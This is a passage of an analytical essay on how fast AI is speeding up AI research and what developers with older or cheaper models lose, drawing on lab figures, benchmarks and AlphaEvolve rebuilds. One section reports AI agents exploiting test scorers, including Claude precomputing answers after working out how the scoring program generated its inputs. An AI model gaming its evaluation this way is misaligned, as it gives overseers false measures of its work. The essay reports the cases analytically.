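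Counting code gives a larger but less reliable estimate of the productivity gain. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code also did work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably not have assigned someone to that work for four years, so counting the fixes as four years of research would overstate their value.

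One of Anthropic's measures does suggest that followers lose a lot by using older models. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without needing correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. At the higher rate, an engineer can start several jobs and leave them running instead of watching each one closely. But better models may not explain the whole increase. The harness may have improved, and staff may have learned which tasks to hand over. In addition, another copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded.

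OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much its researchers use AI. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Until June, agents across the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

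An agent-workday measures running time, and an agent can spend eight hours on a dead end, so the 3.1 figure doesn't mean that OpenAI had quadrupled its research staff. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, but planning takes few words, so this share may understate the agents' part in it.

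The spending figures give a rough idea of what the same help would cost a follower. A hundred researchers who each used $600 a day would spend about $15 million over 250 working days, which a well-funded company could afford. OpenAI pays only the cost of running its models, without the seller's margin, but it gives up chips that could do something else. The share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold over the six months to July 2026, though OpenAI did not publish the share itself.

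OpenAI's closest measure of research speed is the number of experiments per active experimenter. It rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The increase coincided with greater use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But OpenAI also had much more compute than in 2025, and researchers with more compute run more experiments whatever tools they use. The count also doesn't distinguish good experiments from pointless ones. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, but says its staff have the impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research.

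An episode that August offers a rare example of what happens when researchers lose access to a new model. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on a model called Astra after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%. That rise offset about 85% of the drop, so researchers quickly found other uses for most of the freed computing power. (The percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using only about a quarter of the total.) The figures cover the models OpenAI was training and experimenting on, not the ones helping its researchers, and they measure computing power rather than research results.

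### From tasks to overall progress

Neither company's internal figures measure the overall speed-up in research. In the autumn of 2026, METR tried to estimate something close to that for Anthropic, with unusual access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), summarises METR's main finding that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to the same summary, AI's contribution to research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

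On the central estimate, if AI supplied more than half of the extra speed, it alone would have made progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast. That is much more than the 1.15 to 1.2 times that Greenblatt guessed for Anthropic and OpenAI in April, but much less than 4 times, let alone 52.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic made the cuts to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers, so it evidently believes that followers could use such information as well as its models.

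The estimate matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Progress crosses it when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the change is plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs. In a filing for its share offering, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

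By contrast, Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research at Google DeepMind. Some components of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved even in those.

The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic, describing recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people.

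The two accounts may be compatible. Four releases in five weeks are a sign of faster product development, but versions of the same model can share most of the research behind them. AI could also be speeding up research considerably even if overall progress isn't accelerating. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace, and would slow down without it. METR's comparison with an earlier period could instead overstate AI's contribution, because more compute or better organisation can also speed up progress. The two accounts also had different audiences. In a safety report, the company has to state whether it is near a dangerous threshold, while in an interview its chief can explain a run of successful launches.

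### Why a large gain on one task adds so little

Anthropic explains the difference between tasks and overall progress with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that also applies to organisations. Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time. If AI can help with a share p of the work and does that share k times as fast, the whole process becomes

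speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times as fast. However large k gets, the result can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

Suppose a research project takes 100 days without AI: 60 for coding and debugging, 20 for reviewing code, and 20 for choosing experiments and waiting for chips to run them. An older model does the coding and debugging 4 times as fast, which cuts those 60 days to 15 and the project to 55. A newer model could shorten the project further by working faster, by also taking over the review, or both.

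| Model | What it speeds up | How much faster | Project length in days | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | 100 | 1.0 |
| Older | Coding and debugging | 4 times | 55 | 1.8 |
| Newer and faster | Coding and debugging | 8 times | 47.5 | 2.1 |
| Newer and broader | Coding, debugging and review | 4 times | 40 | 2.5 |
| Newer, faster and broader | Coding, debugging and review | 8 times | 30 | 3.3 |

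Doubling the model's coding speed saves only 7.5 days, so a follower with the older model would take 16% longer than a leader with the faster one. Even a model that coded instantly would leave 40 days of other work. But the follower would take 38% longer if the leader's new model were no faster but could also review code, and 83% longer if it were faster as well.

Anthropic ran into this bottleneck as Claude wrote more code than people could review. Claude now checks every proposed change for bugs before anyone merges it. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, which is useful but leaves plenty for people to do. Anthropic has also found that its staff now come up with far more ideas and projects than it can pursue.

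So a follower should worry more about a model that can do something new than about a higher score on work its present model already does well. The jump from 3 to 52 on Anthropic's speed test could help very little if a team spends most of its time waiting for experiments. A modest improvement in choosing experiments could help more, because it would reduce work that no earlier model could. The companies measure abilities like choosing experiments least well.

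The newest model helps a follower even less when chips are scarce. Suppose waiting for experiments takes 10 of the 100 days at the leader, but 50 days at a follower with a fifth of the compute. The follower's project takes 95 days with the older model and 87.5 with the newer one, a saving of only 8%. With the older model and the leader's compute, it would have taken 55 days.

The example treats research as a fixed list of jobs done one after another, which is too pessimistic in some ways. A researcher who finishes the coding early can start a second project while the first waits for chips. People can also use plentiful AI labour to save scarcer resources such as compute, for example by checking an experiment more thoroughly before running it. The share of work that AI can help with may also be larger than 60%. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing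 what breaks and fixing it, and that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work.

If Anthropic is right, and if compute doesn't become the limit instead, using an older model will slow a follower down more. Suppose AI can help with 95 of the 100 days. A model that works 4 times as fast as a person finishes the project in about 29 days, and one that works 8 times as fast finishes in about 17. The follower with the older model would then take 70% longer, compared with 16% when AI could help only with coding and debugging.

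## Seven models set the same 36 research tasks

Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures mostly compare a model with the same company's earlier ones. But a follower may have to choose between companies, and the obvious alternative to an American model is a cheaper Chinese one. For *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Li, Yang and colleagues tested three American and four Chinese models on the same research tasks in June and early July 2026. The team is from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI models.

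The 36 tasks come from *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which collected them from researchers and engineers who had met such problems in their own work. Each task starts with code that works but could be much better. The agent, which is the model and its harness, has 2 to 12 hours to change the code, run it and try again. A program then scores the final version from 0 to 1, usually on test data the agent hasn't seen. Fifteen tasks involve speeding up ordinary software, ten are puzzles, seven involve training or running AI models, and four require fast programs for GPUs, the chips that train those models. Each of the seven models attempted every task three times in the same harness, Anthropic's Claude Code, for a total of 756 runs.

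In one of the model-development tasks, the agent has eight hours and a single GPU to make a small model better at maths problems that involve pictures. It has three sets of training problems, about 5,900 in total, covering geometry diagrams, competition problems and charts. It can edit only two files, the training script and the rules that decide which answers earn a reward. The agent can check its progress on 20 maths problems, and its score depends on 100 others. If the small model loses more than a tenth of its accuracy on general questions about images, the score is zero. One of Claude's attempts scored 0.93 by using all three sets, giving partial credit for some answers and adjusting the training settings.

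Xu and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V4-Pro and earlier versions of GLM and Kimi as open-weight. Neither paper classifies LongCat-2.0, Meituan's own model, as open or closed. Li and colleagues reached the models through their providers' services, so the results apply to any follower that can buy access. A follower that has downloaded DeepSeek's weights can keep using them even if a supplier cuts off its access.

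| Model | Developer | Average score | Best of three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 0.739 | 0.790 | 0.051 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | 0.682 | 0.757 | 0.075 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.663 | 0.772 | 0.109 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 0.652 | 0.750 | 0.098 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | Moonshot | 0.587 | 0.729 | 0.142 |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 0.572 | 0.674 | 0.102 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 0.502 | 0.668 | 0.166 |

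A follower can choose which model to use, so the best Chinese model matters most. That was GLM-5.2, which scored only 0.057 below Opus 4.7 on average and ahead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Meituan had an interest in the outcome, but its model came sixth, another group wrote the tasks, and a program scored them.

But Mythos Preview, which did so well on Anthropic's speed test, already existed in April and was stronger than Opus 4.7. The study therefore measures what a follower loses by using GLM-5.2 instead of Opus 4.7, but not how much more the follower loses by not having Mythos.

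### What three attempts buy

Opus 4.7 beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 0.237 on average. If we keep only each model's best run on each task, the top and bottom models are just 0.122 apart. The weaker models can often find a good solution, but not on every run.

The speed tasks are scored on a logarithmic scale, on which the starting program gets 0 and an expert's version gets 0.5. In one task, the starting program takes 750 milliseconds to compute attention, a central operation in language models, and the expert's version takes 100. On that task, a score gap of 0.237 would mean that one program ran 2.6 times as fast as the other, and a gap of 0.122 would mean 1.6 times as fast.

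Running a cheaper model several times can produce a better result for less money than running an expensive one once. Li and colleagues estimate, without counting discounts for reused text, that a run cost $89.90 on average with Opus 4.7, $33.00 with GLM-5.2, $16.50 with GPT-5.5, $4.30 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $3.90 with LongCat-2.0. The best of three GPT-5.5 runs scored 0.772 on average, compared with 0.739 for a single Opus run, and the three runs together cost about $50. The best of three GLM-5.2 runs also beat a single Opus run, but the three cost about $99. Three DeepSeek runs cost only $13, but the best of them scored just 0.668 on average.

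For the price of one Opus run, a follower could buy 20 DeepSeek runs. The study stops at three runs per task, and the value of the other 17 depends on how much DeepSeek's scores vary between runs of the same task. A model that scores 0.8 half the time and 0 the other half averages 0.4, but its best of three runs averages 0.7, and more runs bring that average closer to a limit of 0.8. A model that scores 0.4 every time gains nothing from repetition. DeepSeek is at least partly like the first model, since 13 of its 57 runs on a subset of 19 tasks scored zero.

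The leader can repeat its runs too, and Opus's best of three beat every other model's. But Opus gained only 0.051 from the extra attempts, so a follower gains more from them than the leader does.

These prices also exclude the cost of the computers. Each run uses a machine for up to 12 hours, sometimes with a GPU. That expense is small here, even for three runs. But if an experiment took a thousand chips for a week, a follower short of compute couldn't run it three times to make up for a weaker model.

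Xu and colleagues' earlier test on the same tasks gives less reason to rely on repeated attempts. Among 11 companies' main models, the gap between the top and bottom models was 0.41 in average score and 0.37 in best-of-three score. Several models stopped far too early or ran out of time before submitting anything. Li and colleagues used a different harness, and their published instructions tell the agent to use its whole time budget. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average rose from 0.38 in the earlier test to 0.50 in the later one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 0.50 to 0.65. A follower may have to get its agents to work steadily before extra attempts help much.

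### Where repetition doesn't help

| Family | Tasks | Top-to-bottom gap, average | Top-to-bottom gap, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU programming | 4 | 0.403 | 0.414 |
| Faster software | 15 | 0.260 | 0.121 |
| Model development | 7 | 0.256 | 0.097 |
| Puzzles | 10 | 0.150 | 0.074 |

The gap nearly closed on puzzles, where GLM-5.2 came first. Extra attempts didn't narrow it on GPU programming. DeepSeek's best of three averaged 0.308 there, half of Opus's score in a typical run. These programs are hard to write. In one task, the agent has to unpack 2,048 compressed streams of data at once. The starting code takes 56 milliseconds, and an expert's version takes about 3.

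This is bad news for a follower with few chips, because faster GPU programs would let it do more with them. But four tasks is a small sample, and the result depends on which models we compare. GLM-5.2 averaged 0.476, about level with GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Some of DeepSeek's weakness here may also be fixable. In 9 of its 12 GPU runs in the earlier test, it spent so long thinking that it took fewer than ten actions before time ran out.

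Model development is the family of tasks closest to what AI companies do. Kimi-K2.7-Code averaged 0.567 on it, but its best of three runs reached 0.806, compared with 0.833 for Opus. Some of the gain from repetition is probably luck. On a test of 100 questions, like the one for picture maths, a model that gets about half of them right will often score five points higher or lower by chance, so the highest of three scores also tends to be the luckiest.

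### Better harnesses and better notes

A follower can also improve the harness, the software around the model. Li and colleagues tried three models in other harnesses. Moonshot's harness raised Kimi's average score by 0.055 and OpenAI's raised GPT-5.5's by 0.019, but the three models' ranking didn't change. No model's best-of-three score varied by more than 0.035 across harnesses, so a better harness mainly made good runs more common.

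Xu and colleagues found much larger harness effects on 25 of the tasks. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.21 in one harness and 0.64 in another that instructed it to keep optimising and not to submit its first working version. In the second harness, the small open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.54 at about seven cents a run. GPT-5.4 scored below 0.54 in all three harnesses the team tried.

A follower could even pay for a stronger model to do this work once. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 watch LongCat-2.0 work on three tasks and revise its harness over four rounds. LongCat's average rose by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on the other software-speed tasks, but did not clearly improve on the rest. The new rules were simple, such as trying a bigger change when progress stalls and restoring the best version before finishing. They would keep working after the follower lost access to Claude.

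Notes from earlier work helped some models. Each model wrote down lessons from one solved task and used them on others. DeepSeek's average score rose by 0.093, and none of its runs scored zero any more. Opus hardly changed. LongCat got slightly worse with its own notes and worse still with notes by GLM-5.2, a stronger model, so a follower can't count on a stronger model's notes to help.

Knowing what worked on the same problem helps far more. *AutoResearchExam*, a September 2026 test from Bespoke Labs, gives agents 24 hours on each of 29 machine learning problems. For 22 of them, the company condensed what agents had learned in long runs into a one-sentence hint. A short run of Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.547 with the hint and 0.441 without it. Its full-length run reached 0.592, so the hint gave about 70% of the benefit of the longer run. For Muse Spark 1.3, the other model in the comparison,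 it gave nearly all of it. If real research works similarly, leaked ideas can save a follower much of the work.

### What the best runs contained

Li and colleagues also took each model's best run on each task, 252 in all, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the solutions by type. The largest group, 111 solutions, combined several well-known techniques. Only three solutions were novel. They came from GLM-5.2, Kimi and LongCat, and none came from the American models. Kimi's solution predicted the next frames of a short video by working out how each part of the picture was moving and shifting the old frame to match.

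The true number of novel solutions may be somewhat higher, because Claude had instructions to treat doubtful cases as ordinary and people checked only the solutions it had marked as novel. Still, none of the seven models invented much. For now, a follower with a weaker model seems to lose more in speed and reliability than in original ideas, which have to come mostly from people.

Another 16 solutions exploited the test. In one task, the agent has to measure how different two strings of letters are, for a million pairs. In one run, Claude worked out how the scoring program generated the pairs, computed all the answers during the warm-up and looked them up once timing began, which earned it a score of 1.0.

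This is a problem for anyone who relies on repeated attempts, because a run that fools the scorer gets a very high score and will often be chosen as the best. GPT-5.5 accounted for 8 of the 16 cases, out of 36 best runs, so its score of 0.772 is probably too high. Evolutionary search carries the same risk because it makes many variants and keeps the best.

### Changing how a model learns

Many of the 36 tasks have a well-known solution that a good engineer would recognise. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) set harder tasks for models from later in the summer. It gave agents the code of ten research projects, each with its own method of training, combining or shrinking a model. The agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the method. The researchers then run the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours. A score of 0.1 means the new method does as well as the original, and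 1 is a perfect result.

Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.250, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.191 and the open-weight Kimi K3 0.174. On average, Opus closed about a sixth of the gap between the original method and a perfect result, and Kimi about a twelfth. More than two-fifths of all attempts scored below 0.1, which means the agent did worse than the original method or produced nothing usable.

The ranking is uncertain. Kimi K3 ran only at its highest level of reasoning effort, while the other models' averages include lower levels, at which models usually did worse. One task, training a small model to play the box-pushing game Sokoban, also has a large effect. Some agents dropped the original trial-and-error training, generated boards with the best moves marked, and trained the model to copy those moves. They scored a perfect 1, which adds about 0.09 to an average over ten tasks. Without Sokoban, and with every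 model at its highest setting, Opus 5 scores 0.231, Kimi K3 0.180 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.162. Opus solved Sokoban at three of its five settings and scored below 0.2 at the other two, so we can't conclude much from Kimi's single failure. Kimi's ten attempts cost $30, compared with $195 for Opus and $626 for Sol at the highest effort level.

Chi and colleagues had a language model classify 263 submissions, not including Kimi's. Of these, 141 changed only how the training ran, such as how long it lasted or how large its steps were. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for instance by giving it a different goal or different data. They scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the first group. These changes may not have caused the higher scores, because stronger models made them more often. Agents also made them more often when they had more time to think, in 8% of submissions at the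 lowest level of effort and 64% at the highest.

Kimi K3 can look level with Opus 5 or far behind it, depending on the work. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites, found the two almost equal at ordinary web programming, with 57 and 58 successes in 63 runs. On 70 difficult tasks from other sciences, Terminal-Bench reported 30% for Opus and under 10% for Kimi. A follower that judged its position by everyday coding would think it was much closer to the leader than it really was.

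Newer American models differ in how they approach long research tasks. Bespoke Labs found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led for about the first three hours, after which Claude Fable 5.1 did better on average. Models that submitted more versions didn't score higher. Astra spent 27.5% of its rounds only adjusting settings, compared with 17% for the open-weight Kimi K3 and 7% for Fable, so open-weight models don't necessarily do this more than closed ones.

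### Research that no program can score

A computer can check the answers to all these tests, but much of research has no such answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested some of that research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the main question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a model for tables no longer resembles the expected data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and GPU time to write a paper on each question. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

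The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering themselves. They read the literature, repaired broken GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the researchers Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The original authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

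The agents struggled when those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after 5. The other tried six approaches on small, artificial tests, dropped them all within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time arguing that no good method existed. Both agents' AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, though both had time and more than half their money left.

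Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, they saw most of the same failures. That agent found more realistic data, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

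The study didn't include a Chinese model, but one could not have scored much lower than Opus 4.8 did. If the leader's next model is good at this kind of work, a follower with a weaker model will find it hard to make up the difference with repeated attempts.

On Li and colleagues' tasks, a program picks the best of three runs at almost no cost, but here somebody has to read the papers. The agents' built-in AI reviewers rejected every draft, but both papers were bad, so we don't know whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. Each agent spent a little over $1,000 on model use, so 20 attempts at one question would cost perhaps $25,000, which a company could easily afford. But a careful review takes an expert days, so finding the best of the 20 could take months.

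## AlphaEvolve and its rebuilds with open models

When a program can judge the results, a developer can have a model write thousands of candidate programs, keep the good ones and build on them. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that does this, in May 2025. Outsiders soon rebuilt it with other models, including one small enough to run on a single graphics card. Their results help show how much of Google's gains came from the model, which a leader can keep to itself, and how much came from the harness, which anyone can copy once they know how it works.

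### A store of programs and a scorer

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the method. The user provides a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a scoring function, which runs a program and returns one or more numbers. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a program from its store, plus a few other good ones for inspiration.
2. It puts them in a prompt with their scores and any background the user has supplied.
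3. A language model proposes a change to the code.
4. The scoring function tests the changed program.
5. The new program goes into the store with its score.

The store keeps a variety of programs as well as the highest scorers, because a search that only refines its current best program can get stuck. Quick tests reject bad programs before the slower tests begin.

Google used two closed models in AlphaEvolve. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many suggestions quickly, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro produced occasional better ones. FunSearch, Google's earlier system from 2023, could change only one short function at a time, needed millions of suggestions and did no better with a larger model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of suggestions and improves with a better model. So how much a better model helps depends partly on the harness.

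Novikov and colleagues at Google also tested the system with parts removed, and both the model and the harness mattered. On a search for faster ways to multiply matrices, the system did worse when it used only a small model. It also did worse when it always started from the original program instead of building on its own improvements.

### What Google gained

To train Gemini, Google's chips multiply very large matrices, which they first have to divide into smaller pieces. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the size of the pieces. This made the multiplication program 23% faster on average but cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. A program that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so the multiplication program must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

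A 1% saving is useful to a company that trains models on thousands of chips, but it is a small part of AI progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, it grows by 1% in a little over three days. The saving in engineers' time may have been more valuable. Novikov and colleagues write that the search took days instead of several months of dedicated work, although Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the earlier time as weeks.

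A second gain came from Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a rule, just a few lines of arithmetic, for assigning jobs to machines so that less capacity is left unused in this way. It recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. By May 2025 Google had used the rule for over a year, so an early version of AlphaEvolve must have found it before Gemini 2.0 came out in December 2024, using an older model that would now be far behind the frontier.

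Recovering 0.7% of a fleet is worth much only if the fleet is very large. With 100,000 machines it frees 700, while a follower with 1,000 machines would free 7 for about the same research effort.

AlphaEvolve also made one version of attention run 32% faster on GPUs and simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, though other design software found the same simplification later in the process. Novikov and colleagues call the gains to Google's own AI development "moderate" and write that each round of feedback takes months.

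Google now relies on the system more. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), it is a regular tool for chip design, and in two days it found better rules for managing fast temporary memory, work that had previously taken people months. Google also sells it to other companies. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google chose which success stories to publish, but a customer could plausibly gain far more than 1%, since Google's engineers had already spent years tuning their own code. A follower with less polished code may also gain more from the same tool.

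### Rebuilding it outside Google

The rebuilds are easiest to compare on the puzzle of fitting 26 circles, without overlaps, into a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible. AlphaEvolve raised the best known total from 2.6340 to 2.6358.

*OpenEvolve* (2025) appeared on 20 May, six days after Google's announcement. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both closed models that anyone could pay to use. The first program arranged the circles in rings and scored about 1.87. After 100 generations the score was 2.32. OpenEvolve's developer then changed the instructions to suggest optimisation techniques, and the search found a program that used a standard numerical solver and scored 2.634.

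The result, 2.634, only equalled the record that AlphaEvolve had beaten by 0.07%. The developer described it as matching AlphaEvolve to within 0.04%. An outsider had copied the method and reached the earlier record in six days, with an important hint from a person.

Later rebuilds beat AlphaEvolve. In September, the Japanese company Sakana AI released *ShinkaEvolve*, which set a new record after trying only 150 programs, compared with thousands for AlphaEvolve. It rejects programs that are too similar to earlier ones before testing them, and it learns which of several language models to use. Some of the improvement may come from newer models rather than these changes. Sakana also applied the system to AI research. *ShinkaEvolve* reports a new way to spread work evenly among the specialised parts of a language model during training, which makes training more stable.

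*CodeEvolve* (2025) followed in October. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, it passed AlphaEvolve's score on circle packing. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. It also beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems under matched settings and budgets, which suggests that followers still had room to improve the harness.

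*ThetaEvolve* (November 2025) used the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning during the search. It set new records on the circle-packing problem and on a problem in mathematical analysis, where AlphaEvolve had lowered a bound from 1.5098 to 1.5053. In tests with two models on four problems, training during the search consistently worked better than searching with a fixed model. The trained models also made faster progress on problems they hadn't trained on. Followers need control of a model's weights to train it this way, so a downloadable model can be more useful here than a stronger one they can only query.

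| System | Published | Models | Total of the radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier record | – | – | 2.6340 |
| AlphaEvolve | 14 May 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro (closed) | 2.6358 |
| OpenEvolve | 20 May 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | 2.634 |
| ShinkaEvolve | September 2025 | A changing mixture | Above AlphaEvolve |
| CodeEvolve | October 2025 | Qwen3-Coder-30B (open-weight) | Above AlphaEvolve |
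| ThetaEvolve | November 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (open-weight) | Above AlphaEvolve |

In January 2026, *Learning to Discover at Test Time* introduced TTT-Discover, which got significantly better results than ThetaEvolve with the same model and compute. Ordinary reinforcement learning is designed to raise a model's average result, but setting a record takes only one excellent result. TTT-Discover therefore changes what the training rewards and how the system chooses earlier solutions to build on. According to the paper, these two changes in method produced the improvement.

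The choice of model probably doesn't matter much on this puzzle, but that may not hold for other problems, because this one is unusually favourable to followers. The old record was already within a tenth of a percent of AlphaEvolve's, and a standard solver can handle most of the problem once a program sets it up properly. The search for faster matrix multiplication, where Google's small model fell behind, is harder. In that search, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. Google also tried more than 50 mathematical problems and beat the best known result on about a fifth of them, whereas the rebuilders could choose problems on which they knew AlphaEvolve had succeeded.

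Parameter counts can be misleading too. DeepSeek trained its 8-billion-parameter model on the reasoning of a much larger model and released it two weeks after Google announced AlphaEvolve. The smaller model may not have been much worse than Gemini 2.0 at this sort of programming.

The dates reflect Google's secrecy more than the difficulty of the rebuild. Google was using AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule by the spring of 2024 at the latest, so it had a version of the method for at least a year before telling anyone. The first copy appeared six days after Google announced it. Google's cloud customers waited longer to buy the original. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for them in December 2025, and general availability followed in July 2026. If Google had published nothing, outsiders would have had to develop the method themselves, although FunSearch would have given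 them a good start.

### Training a small model for research

ThetaEvolve's model learns mainly about the problem it is working on. A follower can instead train a small model for research tasks in general, as FrontisAI did with *Frontis-MA1-35B* (2026). That model was trained from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another open-weight model from Alibaba, and has 35 billion parameters, of which only about 3 billion are active at a time.

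FrontisAI first trained the model on 26,259 examples drawn from programs it had run and scored, then trained it by reinforcement learning on new attempts. The model practised four operations: writing a first solution, improving one, repairing one and combining two. The harness uses the same four operations when it searches.

The main test was 22 past machine learning contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions. Each system had 12 hours and half the capacity of a gaming graphics card for each contest. Three runs per contest gave each system 66 chances to win a medal.

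| Model | Harness | Medals out of 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Standard | 26 |
| Frontis-MA1-35B | Standard | 40 |
| GLM-5.2 | Standard | 41 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Standard | 44 |
| Frontis-MA1-35B | Improved | 47 |

In the same harness, training added 14 medals and brought the small model almost level with GLM-5.2, which did very well on the 36 research tasks. The improved harness, which includes some general advice and searches on several GPUs at once, added another 7 medals without using more total compute.

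On ten tasks from published scientific research, changing the harness helped more than training the model. The original model matched the published result on two tasks in an older harness and on five in FrontisAI's. The trained model matched it on seven in FrontisAI's harness. Ten tasks are too few for a precise comparison, and FrontisAI gives no result for the trained model in the older harness. We therefore can't tell whether the two gains are independent or whether the training helps mainly because the model practised the operations that FrontisAI's harness requires.

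This makes any general split of credit between model and harness doubtful. A harness can add a lot to a model that stops too early but nothing to one that doesn't, and a model trained for one harness may do poorly in another.

*Frontis-MA1*, the accompanying paper, reports that the small model in its improved harness did better on the Kaggle contests than GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own harness, and came close to GPT-5.6 Sol and the vastly larger Kimi K3. This result shows how far a follower can get on one kind of work with modest hardware. It doesn't make the small model a substitute for Sol on other work, since FrontisAI trained it for this kind of task and OpenAI sells Sol for general use.

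The model's licence forbids commercial use, but a company could repeat the training itself. FrontisAI has published its code and examples, and the first stage of training ran on only eight GPUs.

### An agent that rewrites its own harness

People designed all these harnesses, even if models helped. Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, tried to automate the design too. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the result, AIDE².

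The system has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent works on a set of research tasks with a fixed dollar budget for each. In the outer loop, another agent reads the first agent's code and scores, then rewrites the code. The new version replaces the old one if it does better on test data that the inner agent can't see. Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven. The inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own commercial agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

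The gains also carried over to four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection, where the final agent matched or beat Weco's commercial one. Two further runs of the experiment kept only two and four rewrites, so the seven kept in the first run may have been luck.

The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring program and reread its entire history whenever it drafted or improved a solution. The final version keeps several approaches going and reads a short summary instead of the full history. Its prompts were 7 times shorter on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others, which left more money for further attempts.

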